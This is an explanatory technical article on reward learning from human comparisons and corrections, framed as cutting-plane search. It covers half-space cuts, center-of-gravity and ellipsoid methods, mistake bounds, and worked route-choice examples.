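# Reward learning as cutting-plane search with unreliable human answers

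## Reward learning from comparisons and cutting-plane search

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from their judgments instead of being given a hand-written objective. The most common judgment is a comparison, in which a person looks at two outcomes, such as two drives of a car or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. One algorithm uses many such picks to fit a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and a second algorithm then looks for behavior that scores well. Developers of large language models use this method and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), it is popular partly because people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

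Cutting-plane methods come from convex optimization and go back to the 1960s. They locate an unknown point by keeping a region that must contain it and cutting off part of that region at each step. Bisecting an interval is the simplest case.

A human comparison can act as a cut in a cutting-plane search. If the person's choice reflects their real preferences, it rules out every candidate reward function that would have predicted the other choice. Cutting-plane theory has precise results on how many cuts a search needs, and these may also show how many human answers a reward learner needs.

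### A comparison is a half-space

A vector x of d numbers, called features, describes an outcome. For a car trip, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses features such as the trip's duration in seconds and its cost in dollars. A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The learner does not know the person's true weights, w*.

Suppose the person says that x is better than y. If the pick follows the true weights, then w*·x ≥ w*·y, and moving everything to one side gives

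w*·(x − y) ≥ 0.

The learner knows x and y, so this is a constraint on w*. It means that w* makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with the difference vector x − y. The weight vectors that satisfy the constraint fill a half-space bounded by the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to x − y. Weights on the other side would give y the higher reward, so the learner can rule them out. After several comparisons, the remaining weights form an intersection of half-spaces, which is a convex cone.

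Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any pick, because the constant cancels in the difference. Doubling all the weights doesn't change any pick either, so comparisons can reveal at most the direction of w*. Shi and Knox therefore treat the weights as a point on the unit sphere, which leaves d − 1 unknowns instead of d. Comparisons also identify only the parts of the weight vector that affect reward differences, as Liu and colleagues point out. If cost and duration rose and fell in fixed proportion in every pair a person saw, no number of answers would separate the two weights.

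A linear reward can still represent complicated functions of the outcome, since its features can themselves be complicated. Reward models for language are linear in their last step. The network turns a prompt and response into a long vector (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues' table, and 12,288 for GPT-3), and a "reward head" takes a weighted sum of it. But developers usually train the network together with the head, so the features change during learning, and a comparison defines a half-space of weights only if the network is frozen. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) applies cuts to reward functions in general. A true preference confines the parameters to those that rank the pair correctly. That set has a flat boundary through the origin when the reward is linear in its parameters, and can have a curved one otherwise.

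Choosing questions by how much of the space they remove is an established idea in robotics. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a system synthesize pairs of driving trajectories to remove as much volume as possible from the space of candidate rewards, and then ran a user study. They kept a probability distribution over the candidates, whereas Shi and Knox discard any candidate that contradicts an answer. This brings reward learning much closer to classical cutting planes, but it requires completely reliable answers. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes the teacher as "noiseless" when it states the half-space rule.

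### The cutting-plane loop

In its classical form the search is for any point of a convex target set K that lies somewhere inside a known region S₀. The searcher has no description of K and can only consult a separation oracle. TTIC's *Cutting-plane Methods* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines this as a procedure that takes a point c in S₀ and returns one of two things:

- a certificate that c belongs to K, or
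- an open half-space H that contains all of K and does not contain c.

The second kind of reply is a valid cut. Its boundary separates the queried point from the target, so the searcher can discard everything outside H without losing any of K. Convexity matters here because a set has a separation oracle if and only if it is convex, as *A Faster Cutting Plane Method and its Implications* (Lee, Sidford and Wong, 2015) notes.

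The loop itself is short.

1. Start with a region that certainly contains K.
2. Choose a point c near the middle of the current region.
3. Query the oracle at c, and stop if c is in K.
4. Otherwise keep only the part of the region inside the returned half-space, and go back to step 2.

Most of the theory concerns step 2. The searcher cannot know in advance which part of the region a cut will remove. A query near the edge might remove nearly everything or very little. In *Localization and Cutting-Plane Methods*, Boyd describes the current region as the searcher's uncertainty about the answer, and the aim as making the next region small no matter which cut comes back. This favors querying a point near the center.

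When a person answers the queries in this loop, K is a small ball of acceptable weights around w*. The learner picks a center c of the candidate region and builds two outcomes, x and y, whose difference x − y is perpendicular to c. The hyperplane perpendicular to x − y then passes through c, and the person's choice determines which side of it the learner keeps. Shi and Knox construct their pairs this way, inventing trajectories rather than drawing them from a dataset. They scale the difference so that the minutes and dollars look sensible to the person answering, and they describe this setup as equivalent to the separation-oracle setting.

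### Counting the cuts

In one dimension, each answer halves an interval, so the searcher gains exactly one bit about the target's location. In d dimensions, the searcher measures progress by volume instead of length. As long as no queried point has landed in K, every cut has been valid and the current region still contains all of K, so the region's volume is at least K's. Once the region's volume falls below K's, one of the earlier queries must have landed in K.

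The center-of-gravity method, which Levin and Newman discovered independently in 1965, removes a guaranteed fraction of the region's volume with each cut. It queries the average point of the region. For an interval this is the midpoint, so each cut removes half. In higher dimensions a plane through the center of gravity can split the region unevenly, but Grünbaum (1960) proved in *Partitions of Mass-Distributions and of Convex Bodies by Hyperplanes* that in d dimensions each side contains at least (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume. This bound is 1/2 on a line and 4/9 in the plane, and it declines towards 1/e, about 0.37, as d grows.

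The proof reduces every convex body to a cone. It starts with a hyperplane through the center of gravity and replaces each parallel slice of the body with a round slice of the same size, which leaves the volume on both sides unchanged. It then replaces the smaller side with a cone of equal volume standing on the hyperplane, and extends that cone through the hyperplane until the volume of the other side matches too. This can only shift the center of gravity towards the tip, so the tip side holds at least as much volume as it would if the cut went through the cone's own center of gravity. That point divides the cone's height in the ratio 1 to d, measured from the base, so the part towards the tip is a copy of the whole cone scaled by d/(d + 1) in each of d directions. The bound cannot be improved, because cones attain it.

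Every central cut therefore removes at least 37% of the volume, whatever the dimension, and leaves at most 63%. Suppose the starting region fits in a ball of radius R and the target contains a ball of radius r. The volumes of the two balls differ by a factor (R/r)^d. If T queries have all missed the target, then

(r/R)^d ≤ (1 − 1/e)^T.

Taking logarithms gives Boyd's bound, T ≤ 1.51 d log₂(R/r). With R = 1 and r = ε, this is of order d log(1/ε). For ten unknown weights and a target radius one hundredth of the starting radius, the bound is about 100 answers. It grows in proportion to d because shrinking a region tenfold in every direction shrinks its volume by a factor of 10^d. The constant 1.51 comes from assuming the worst possible split each time.

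In general, no method can do better than this order. Bubeck's monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014) cites a matching lower bound by Nemirovski and Yudin for small ε, and *On finding exact solutions of linear programs in the oracle model* (2026) still describes d log(dR/ε) calls as asymptotically optimal.

The volume argument guarantees that some queried point was good, and in the classical setting the oracle identifies which one. In reward learning, a person who compares two trips never certifies that a weight vector is close enough to w*, so the learner has to judge by the shape of the remaining region. That region can have a small volume and still leave large uncertainty. Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016) illustrate this in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* with a long, thin rectangle. A cut along it and a cut across it both halve the area, but only the cut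 across it shortens the long side. In their problem, the learner tries to predict a weighted sum to within ε and doesn't choose the directions of the cuts. Always cutting through the center of gravity can then lead to order d² log(1/(ε√d)) mistakes. Their algorithm tracks the region's width in each direction, disregards directions that are already narrow, and makes only order d log(d/ε) mistakes. A learner that writes its own questions is less vulnerable to this problem because it can choose cuts across the long side, but it still has to track widths as well as volume.

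### Other centers

Computing the center of gravity exactly is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem), but an approximate center is enough. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the optimization theorist Yu. E. Nesterov's work, is therefore a little harsh in citing this hardness to call the method optimal in its number of oracle calls but not implementable. In *ConvexOptimizationII-Lecture06*, Boyd describes a random walk named hit-and-run that finds an approximate center. From a point in the region, the walk picks a random direction, jumps to a random place on the line segment inside the region, and repeats, and the average of the points approximates the center. When each oracle call is a question to a person, a lot of computing per question may also be worth the money.

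Other methods query a point that is easier to compute. The ellipsoid method encloses the candidate region in an ellipsoid, queries the ellipsoid's center, and needs on the order of d² log(1/ε) calls. The analytic-center method queries the point that maximizes the product of the distances to the region's faces. Vaidya's volumetric-center method defines an ellipsoid around each interior point, with a shape that depends on the point's distances to the faces, and queries the point whose ellipsoid is largest.

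Let κ = dR/ε. Lee and colleagues list order d log κ calls for the volumetric center and d log² κ for the analytic center. Shi and Knox give d log κ for both, although both papers cite the same 1995 algorithm by Atkinson and Vaidya for the analytic center. The larger figure is safer to use because Lee and colleagues discuss the gap at some length and describe a near-optimal analysis of analytic centers as an open question.

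### Three questions about a trip

Suppose a traveler cares only about saving time and money. Since only the direction of the weights matters, we can make them add up to 1, with a for each minute and 1 − a for each dollar. The reward of a trip is then −(a × minutes + (1 − a) × dollars), and the traveler would pay a/(1 − a) dollars to save a minute. The candidate region for a is the interval from 0 to 1, and its center of gravity is the midpoint.

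Suppose the traveler values a minute at 40 cents, so that the true a, which the learner must estimate, is 2/7, or about 0.286. The learner starts at the midpoint, a = 0.5, where a minute is worth a dollar, and offers to save the traveler ten minutes for ten dollars. It constructs each later question the same way from the new midpoint.

| Question | Pick | Constraint | Surviving a | Value of a minute |
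|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 min for $20, or 30 min for $10 | slower trip | 10a ≤ 10(1 − a) | 0 to 0.5 | $0 to $1 |
| 20 min for $20, or 50 min for $10 | faster trip | 30a ≥ 10(1 − a) | 0.25 to 0.5 | 33¢ to $1 |
| 20 min for $16, or 30 min for $10 | slower trip | 10a ≤ 6(1 − a) | 0.25 to 0.375 | 33¢ to 60¢ |

Three answers have cut the interval to an eighth of its original length, and seven more would cut it to less than a thousandth. If the learner had counted fares in cents, its first midpoint would have been one cent per minute, and it would have needed six or seven answers instead of three to reach a range of similar size. The number of answers needed grows with the logarithm of the precision, so a bad choice of units adds only a few.

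The example works because the traveler answers every question correctly. The loop never reopens a discarded region, so if the traveler had taken the $20 trip on a whim at the first question, the search would have continued among values of a above 0.5 and never returned to 0.286. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), which learns linear preferences with several methods, including a cutting-plane method, assumes exact answers to isolate the number of questions. But it warns that human responses may be noisy, especially when two options have nearly equal value. A learner that keeps cutting through the center of a shrinking region will end up asking about such pairs, which leaves open whether a person behaves like the oracle in these theorems.

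## Which human answers act as a separation oracle

A separation oracle takes a point and returns a hyperplane. When a person compares two trips, the learner has already fixed the hyperplane by choosing the pair, and the person only picks a side. The equivalence that Shi and Knox describe therefore depends on which pairs the learner can offer and on what it is searching for. People can also correct the learner's behavior instead of comparing pairs, and a learner can search directly for the best outcome instead of the weights behind it. All of these fit the cutting-plane loop, but the person's answer has a different role in each.

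### Comparing outcomes to find the weights

A central question compares a pair x and y that the learner's current candidate c scores equally, so c·(x − y) = 0. The pair fixes the cut except for which side to keep, so the answer adds at most one bit.

These hyperplanes all pass through the origin, but they can cut the region anywhere because making the weights add up to 1 confines the candidates to a flat slice of weight space. Within that slice, the hyperplane α·w = β is the same as (α − β**1**)·w = 0, where **1** is a vector of ones. Any pair with x − y proportional to α − β**1** makes that cut. For example, the traveler's third question had to cut at a = 0.375, which gives (0.625, −0.375), or ten minutes against six dollars. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) requires that weights on the hyperplane give both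 options equal utility and that weights on opposite sides not give the same option strictly higher utility.

If the learner can invent outcomes, a suitable pair exists whenever there are at least two features. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* constructs one by scaling c to a vector b of length 1, choosing a unit direction z perpendicular to b, and asking about b + τz and b − τz, each rescaled to length 1. The two vectors have the same length before rescaling, so their difference stays parallel to z and the cut goes through c. The number τ controls how far apart the outcomes are, and the algorithm caps it so that no feature becomes negative. When all the weights in c are positive, z must have both positive and negative entries, so a central question always involves a trade-off and can't compare a trip with one that is both faster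 and cheaper.

The drawback is that the person may have to judge outcomes that nobody can deliver. The transplant profiles, for example, are hypothetical and need not match any feasible allocation policy. Shi and Knox see this freedom as an advantage because the learner can round the numbers to make them easier to read. But rounding moves the cut. If the traveler's third question had offered the faster trip for $15 instead of $16, it would have cut the interval from 0.25 to 0.5 at one third, and the guaranteed reduction would have fallen from a half to a third. That loss seems acceptable in exchange for a question people can answer easily.

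More complicated preference models can add further conditions. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) presents a method for learning how a person values gains and losses and distorts probabilities. It proves that the question the method constructs cuts through the analytic center if two vectors used in the construction have no zero components.

Often the learner can only offer outcomes that some plan would produce. *Learning Submodular Objectives for Team Environmental Monitoring* (Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith, 2021) studies a fleet of robots that choose which sites to visit on a limited travel budget. A person compares two sets of tours. The paper calls a cut valid if its hyperplane passes through the interior of the candidate region, and tests this with two linear programs, one to find surviving weights that favor the first set of tours and one to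 find surviving weights that favor the second. If both exist, the answer will remove part of the region, though it may be only a small part.

Wilde and colleagues keep the tours that the person preferred last time and look for the rival that could make those tours look worst, rather than aiming for the center. Finding this rival exactly is NP-hard, so they approximate it. In simulations with 17 regions and 51 weights, their method collected 95% of the reward of near-optimal tours after 20 answers, compared with 82% for a method based on information gain. Twenty answers are far too few to determine 51 weights, so a learner can find good behavior long before it knows the reward.

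The environment also limits which pairs of trajectories are available. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) notes that a single environment may not represent the full feature space. For example, a map without toll roads has no two routes that trade money for time. *CRED* (2026), a later paper on the same approach, therefore varies the environment as well as the trajectories. Within each environment, it samples weights from the current belief distribution, generates candidate trajectories from them, and picks the most informative pair.

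### Pairs from a fixed dataset

With a fixed dataset, the learner can't place its cuts freely. A set of N recorded outcomes contains at most N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and their hyperplanes divide weight space into a finite number of cells. Usually none of these hyperplanes passes through c, so the learner has to use one that passes nearby. Once the candidate region has shrunk to a single cell, the learner can predict the answer to every remaining pair and has nothing more to learn from them. Suppose the recorded pairs of trips only test whether a minute is worth more than 20 cents, one dollar or two dollars. If a traveler who values a minute at 40 cents answers all of them, the learner will still know only that the value is between 20 cents and one dollar.

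*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that this gap is general. A learner can efficiently learn to predict a person's answers to new pairs from passively collected ones. But for many data distributions it cannot recover the weights without strong modeling assumptions, even if every answer is correct. It can recover the weights if it chooses the pairs itself. Good predictions may be enough for outcomes like those in the dataset, but an algorithm that optimizes the learned reward can reach quite different outcomes, where the remaining uncertainty about the weights matters.

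Many practical systems fall in between. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) picks each question from a pool of unlabeled pairs until its budget runs out. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) starts with a continuous space of trajectories but samples a limited number of pairs from it because an exhaustive search is intractable. Early on, a large and varied pool will usually contain a nearly central cut, but as the region shrinks, fewer pairs cut it at all.

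Even a comparison whose hyperplane passes exactly through the center c can cut off part of K, the ball of acceptable weights, which a separation oracle never does. The volume argument requires every cut to keep all of K. In one dimension, a cut at c can split K only if c is already inside it, but in higher dimensions a hyperplane through c can run through K even when c is far away. The person then names the side that contains w*, and the learner discards the part of K on the other side. A true oracle for K would return a hyperplane that avoids this, but here the learner chose the hyperplane's direction without knowing where K was. A bound on oracle calls therefore doesn't automatically give a bound on comparisons.

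### Correcting the learner's own choice

Now suppose the learner acts on its candidate weights c and the person replies with something better. Let x_c be the learner's choice. It is optimal under c, so c·x_c ≥ c·x for every available outcome x. If the person replies with x′ because it is better under w*, then

w*·(x′ − x_c) > 0 ≥ c·(x′ − x_c).

The hyperplane perpendicular to x′ − x_c therefore has w* strictly on one side, and c on the other side or on the hyperplane itself. The learner doesn't have to search for a balanced pair, because optimizing its route under c guarantees the separation. But if its planner returns a suboptimal route, the person's better route may also be better under c, in which case the correction might not exclude c.

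For example, suppose an app estimates that a minute is worth a dollar to the traveler. It can choose a 20-minute route for $20, a 30-minute route for $14 or a 45-minute route for $9, and it picks the fastest. The traveler, who values a minute at 40 cents, would prefer either of the others. If they reply with the 30-minute route, their answer shows that they value a minute at less than 60 cents. If they reply with the 45-minute route, the bound is 44 cents. A central comparison would only have shown that the value was below a dollar. Corrections can cut deeper than comparisons, but the app can't choose which cut it gets.

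The choice of reply also affects which acceptable weights remain. The 30-minute route is the best of the three for anyone who values a minute at between 33 and 60 cents, so any estimate in that range is acceptable. Replying with the 30-minute route keeps the whole range, while replying with the 45-minute route discards part of it. In general, a person who always replies with their favorite outcome keeps every weight vector under which that outcome is best, and so acts as a separation oracle for that whole set. A person who replies with any improvement is a separation oracle only for w*.

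People can also give the oracle's other reply, acceptance, by leaving the behavior unchanged. Unlike a comparison, this certifies that the behavior is right, although several weight vectors may produce it.

A robot that moves continuously rarely has just a few alternatives to choose from. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020), Jin, Murphey and colleagues let a person push the robot in some direction, such as left or right, and ignored the force of the push. They assumed that the push makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the direction in which the person's true cost falls fastest. In their model, the slope of the cost depends linearly on the unknown weights, so this assumption becomes a linear inequality on w*. The robot's current motion minimizes the cost under its current guess c, so the slope under c is zero and each push produces a cut whose hyperplane passes through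 c.

Pushes are also easier to get right than complete alternatives. As the robot approaches the desired motion, the set of better motions shrinks, so a person who must specify the size of a correction can easily overshoot. A push only has to point into the correct half of the robot's input space.

The person's push determines how the hyperplane is rotated around c. Jin and colleagues show that one push can remove much of the region and another very little. The only protection against small cuts is a good choice of c. They use the center of the largest ellipsoid inside the region, which guarantees some reduction in volume for any valid push. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) makes the same choice for learning safety constraints and notes that the center of the largest inscribed ball lacks such a guarantee.

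Even with a guaranteed loss of volume, the region can still be long and thin, as in the rectangle example. A passenger who comments mostly on speed will narrow the region along one direction and leave it wide in others. The learner could then choose a comparison that tests following distance, but if it relies on corrections, it has to wait for the passenger to bring that up.

*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (2021) also considers a "weak" separation oracle, which commits to the direction of its hyperplane before it receives the query and chooses only the sign afterwards. The difference matters only if the learner randomizes, because an adversary can predict a deterministic learner's queries. A person who watches the robot before pushing it is more like the ordinary oracle.

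### Searching for the best outcome directly

A learner may not need weights. It could instead search for the person's most preferred outcome x*, such as the ideal settings of a prosthetic leg, by asking which of two settings feels better. The candidate region then lies in outcome space, where a comparison no longer cuts it in two.

Suppose the person prefers y to x, and assume only that their preferences are convex, meaning that for any outcome, the set of outcomes at least as good is convex. The outcomes at least as good as y then form a convex set that contains y and x* but not x. It follows only that x* is not x or any point directly behind x as seen from y, because x would then lie in the set. In one dimension, the excluded points form a half-line, so the comparison gives a good cut. In two or more dimensions, they form a ray, which has no volume. The learner could discard a half-space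 with more information about the shape of the preferences. For instance, if the person's satisfaction depended only on distance from x*, then x* would have to lie on y's side of the plane halfway between x and y.

*Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) instead builds a cut from many comparisons. The level set through x is the surface of outcomes that the person finds exactly as good as x. Its normal n is the unit vector perpendicular to the surface at x, pointing toward worse outcomes. If preferences are convex, every outcome y at least as good as x, including x*, satisfies n·(y − x) ≤ 0, so finding n gives a valid cut through x.

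Their method assumes that the person can rank any two outcomes, that the rankings are transitive, and that every answer is correct. It also assumes that ties occur only on the level surface and never fill a solid region. The surface must be regular at x, meaning that two balls of some radius r touch it there, one entirely among the outcomes at least as good as x and the other entirely outside them. This excludes corners and gives the surface a single normal at x.

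The basic comparison is between x and x + hu, where u is a unit direction and h is a small distance. If x + hu is at least as good as x, then n·u ≤ h/(2r). If x is at least as good as x + hu, then n·u ≥ −h/(2r). These margins come from the two balls. For example, a step that pointed inward more steeply than the second bound allows would land inside the inner ball, so x + hu would be strictly better than x. For small h, each answer therefore gives the sign of n·u unless u is nearly tangent to the surface.

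The method finds the normal n indirectly, by collecting d − 1 mutually perpendicular directions that are nearly tangent to the surface. This leaves only one line along which n can lie.

1. Choose d random perpendicular directions q₁, …, q_d, and set v₁ = q₁.
2. In the plane of v₁ and q₂, compare x with a step in some direction and a step in the opposite direction. If both steps are at least as good as x, or neither is better than x, that direction is already nearly tangent. Otherwise, one more comparison finds a quarter-circle with a good direction at one end and a bad one at the other.
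3. Test the direction halfway along the arc and keep the half whose ends still disagree. After T halvings, the last midpoint y₁ is nearly tangent, with |n·y₁| ≤ h/(2r) + π/2^(T+2).
4. Let v₂ be the direction in the same plane perpendicular to y₁. Repeat the search in the plane of v₂ and q₃, and continue until there are d − 1 tangent directions.
5. The remaining direction v_d is approximately n or −n. One last comparison determines the sign.

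Each plane takes at most T + 3 comparisons, so the total is at most (d − 1)(T + 3) + 1. With a small enough h, Scheinberg and Xiong estimate the normal to within error ε using at most (d − 1)⌈log₂(51√(d − 1)/ε)⌉ + 1 comparisons, which is of order d log(d/ε). For ten features and an error of 0.01, the bound is 127 comparisons. They report that an earlier method, which kept a cone of possible normals and cut it with each comparison, needed a number of comparisons that grew with d².

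That earlier method treated n much as a reward learner treats w*. If the reward is linear, the two problems are the same, because the normal points opposite to w* at every outcome and a single estimate is enough. If preferences are curved, the normal varies between outcomes, so each new query point needs a new estimate. The best cutting-plane methods again need about d log(dR/ε) cuts, where ε is now the target distance from x*. Scheinberg and Xiong multiply this by the number of comparisons needed to estimate each normal and get about d² comparisons, up to logarithms. The earlier ten-weight example needed about 100 cuts, which would take about 12,700 questions at 127 comparisons per cut.

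This multiplication treats the estimated normals as reliable. An error of ε in a normal can put x* on the wrong side of the hyperplane by up to ε times the distance between x and x*, so a careful implementation would shift each hyperplane outward slightly. The extra accuracy adds only logarithmic factors.

The assumption of perfect answers is harder to satisfy. With ten features and an error of 0.01, the guarantee requires h to be at most about r/2,400, and r can shrink as the search approaches x*. A person would have to distinguish almost identical outcomes thousands of times. Scheinberg and Xiong acknowledge that comparisons between very close points are less robust in practice. They also give a version that works without knowing r. It halves h until a step in at least one of two opposite directions is at least as good as x. Convexity then guarantees that the sign of n·u is correct. This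 roughly doubles the comparisons when d is large, and it can make the steps even smaller.

For high-dimensional problems, they prefer to step against the estimated normal and then estimate it again, without keeping a candidate region. Under an extra condition on how fast r shrinks near x*, this takes about dD²/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where D is the initial distance from x*. This count grows more slowly with the number of features than the cutting-plane count, but much faster with the required accuracy.

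| Use of the answers | Who picks the cut | Answers per cut | What the search locates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons to find weights | The learner, from the pairs it can offer | 1 | The direction of w* |
| Corrections | The person chooses the direction; the learner chooses the candidate to correct | 1 | w*, or weights that produce behavior the person accepts |
| Comparisons to find the best outcome | The learner chooses the point; the person's level set fixes the direction | About d log(d/ε) | The most preferred outcome x* |

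## The ellipsoid method with a human who corrects mistakes

The person making a correction decides the direction of the cut, so the learner needs a center that guarantees progress in every direction. The ellipsoid method computes such a center with a few lines of arithmetic. After each cut, the learner replaces the remaining half of its ellipsoid with the smallest ellipsoid that encloses that half.

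### The ellipsoid update

A center c and a positive definite matrix P describe an ellipsoid, the set of all w with (w − c)ᵀP⁻¹(w − c) ≤ 1. Suppose a correction shows that g·(w* − c) ≥ 0 for some vector g that the learner can compute. Let b = Pg/√(gᵀPg), which is the step from c to the point of the ellipsoid that lies farthest in the direction g. In two or more dimensions, the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half has

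c⁺ = c + b/(d + 1),

P⁺ = d²/(d² − 1) × (P − 2bbᵀ/(d + 1)).

If the old ellipsoid is a ball, the new one is shorter along b by a factor d/(d + 1) and slightly longer in the other d − 1 directions, by a factor d/√(d² − 1). Multiplying these factors gives the change in volume, and applying 1 + t ≤ eᵗ to each part bounds it:

(d/(d + 1)) × (d²/(d² − 1))^((d−1)/2) ≤ e^(−1/(d+1)) × e^(1/(2(d+1))) = e^(−1/(2(d+1))).

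The same bound holds for every ellipsoid, because a linear change of coordinates turns any ellipsoid into a ball and preserves ratios of volumes. With ten weights, each step is guaranteed to reduce the volume by only about 4%, compared with 37% for the center-of-gravity method. The cut removes half of the ellipsoid, but the new ellipsoid drawn around the remaining half is almost as large as the old one.

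In the traveler example, the app now has two unknowns, the dollar value of a minute and of a change of trains. Fares count dollar for dollar, which fixes the scale of the weights. The app starts with an ellipse centered on $1 a minute and $5 a change, extending $1 and $5 to either side, so c = (1, 5) and P has 1 and 25 on its diagonal. Two routes have the same fare. One takes 20 minutes with three changes, and the other takes 40 minutes with none. The app estimates that the fast route costs $35 in time and changes and the direct one $40, so it picks the fast one. The traveler's true values are 40 cents a minute and $4 a change, which makes the costs $20 and $16, so they reply with the direct route.

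Minutes and changes both count against a route, so g = (−20, 3). Then √(gᵀPg) = √(400 + 225) = 25 and b = (−0.8, 3). The new center is (0.73, 6), and P⁺ has diagonal entries 0.76 and 25.33 and off-diagonal entries 2.13. The area falls by 23%, from 15.7 to 12.1, more than the guaranteed 15%.

The estimate for a minute is now closer to the truth, but the estimate for a change has moved further from it, from $5 to $6, because one correction constrains only a combination of the weights. The new ellipse also includes values up to $11.03 a change, although the app began with a limit of $10. Still, the direct route scores better at the new center, so the app would not repeat this mistake.

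### Correcting only costly mistakes

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this update to prove a guarantee about human supervision. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's reward from their behavior. In their model, the person's reward weights w* stay the same across a long series of tasks, and each task adds its own reward, with weights u that the learner knows. When a car has to park, for example, u rewards getting into the space, while w* covers courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighboring cars.

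1. A task arrives with its available outcomes and its u. An adversary may choose the tasks.
2. The learner proposes the outcome x_c that maximizes (u + c)·x, where c is the center of its ellipsoid.
3. The person compares x_c with the best available outcome, x*. If the loss, (u + w*)·(x* − x_c), is at most ε, they do nothing, and the learner keeps its ellipsoid.
4. If the loss is larger, the person reveals x*. The learner cuts through c, keeps the side where (w − c)·(x* − x_c) ≥ 0, and computes the new ellipsoid.

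An outcome is a whole policy, described by how often it visits each state, with later visits counting for less. This makes the reward linear in the outcome even without hand-designed features. The number d is the number of states minus one, or the number of features if the reward is a weighted sum of features. The bound doesn't depend on the number of policies, which grows exponentially with the number of states.

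Amin and colleagues assume that every weight lies between −1 and 1 and that the absolute values of an outcome's entries add up to at most 1. They prove that the learner then makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, however many tasks it faces. This bound is of order d² log(d/ε).

The proof begins with two facts about a mistake. Write g for x* − x_c. The mistake cost more than ε, and the learner preferred x_c under its own estimate, so

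(u + w*)·g > ε and (u + c)·g ≤ 0.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first removes the task reward and leaves (w* − c)·g > ε. The true weights are therefore on the correct side of the cut, with some room to spare. Now take any weight vector w that the cut discards. It satisfies (w − c)·g < 0, and another subtraction gives

(w* − w)·g > ε.

The absolute values of the entries in g add up to at most 2, so the left side is at most twice the largest difference between a weight in w* and the same weight in w. The learner therefore never discards a vector that is within ε/2 of w* in every weight.

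The rest of the proof depends on this protected neighborhood. Because the person lets small mistakes go, the cuts never remove a small ball around w*, so the remaining volume can't fall below the ball's. If the person corrected every mistake, however small, w* would still remain, but the cuts could pass closer and closer to it and the volume could keep falling forever. Central comparisons don't guarantee that such a ball remains.

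The starting cube fits inside a ball of radius √d, and the set of surviving weights always contains a ball of radius ε/4. (The radius is ε/4 instead of ε/2 because w* may lie in a corner of the cube.) The logarithm of the ellipsoid's volume can therefore fall by at most d ln(4√d/ε), and each mistake lowers it by at least 1/(2(d + 1)). Dividing the maximum total fall by the minimum fall per mistake gives the bound on the number of mistakes.

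Amin and colleagues also show that no learner can avoid order d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. Their adversary keeps asking whether one weight lies above or below the middle of its remaining range, a question any learner gets wrong about half the time. The upper bound is larger by roughly a factor of d because the learner uses an ellipsoid. A learner that proposed outcomes from the center of gravity could use the same protected neighborhood and remove at least 37% of the volume with each mistake. It would then make about 2.2d ln(4/ε) mistakes, which is the same order as the lower bound.

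People can rarely write down a complete policy, so Amin and colleagues also analyze a version in which the person demonstrates a single run. The run starts from the state where the learner erred, because a run from the beginning might never reach it. One run is a noisy sample of a policy, so the learner has to combine a batch of corrections before each cut. This raises the mistake bound to order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerated loss then roughly quadruples the bound, whereas with complete policies it would add only a fixed number of mistakes for a given d.

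### Good decisions with wrong weights

In the bound, ε limits the loss of a decision, not the error of the weights. If every route the app is given is direct, its estimate of the weight for a change of trains can stay wrong forever without causing a mistake.

Amin and colleagues give conditions under which the weights become accurate. If no possible task could still produce a mistake, then c is within ε of w* in every weight. But a learner that doesn't choose its tasks can't bring this about. If the available outcomes are fixed and the learner can choose the task rewards, it can recover the weights as long as the outcomes vary in every direction. The less they vary in some direction, the less accurate the recovered weights are.

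If the learner has full control over the tasks, order log(1/ε) demonstrations are enough, whatever the number of states. The learner builds a world in which every state offers a choice between staying put and moving to a reference state worth zero. The person's policy then shows, for every state at once, whether its total reward is above or below zero, and the learner bisects all the weights in parallel. Each demonstration contains one decision per state, so the total number of decisions still grows with the number of states.

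The dimension can also be larger than it looks. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, consider sepsis treatments where the right reward depends on a patient's age, weight and other fixed characteristics. If each characteristic can change how much each feature of the patient's condition counts toward the reward, ten characteristics and ten features make 100 unknowns, and d² is 10,000. Their ellipsoid method requires more from the physician than their other methods do, because the physician has to judge whether the proposed treatment is optimal and, if it isn't, demonstrate a better one.

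### Pushing a robot in the right direction

For the directional corrections described earlier, Jin and colleagues prove a bound of a similar order. With their choice of center, each valid push removes at least a fraction 1/d of the volume. If the weights start between −R and R, the volume falls below (2ε)^d after at most

d ln(R/ε) / (−ln(1 − 1/d))

pushes, or about d² ln(R/ε) when d is large. For a simulated pendulum with four unknown weights, the limit was 55.

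Here ε describes only the region's volume, so a long, thin region could still leave a large error in the weights. Jin and colleagues call ε an indicator of the distance to the true weights, and the weights did converge in their simulations.

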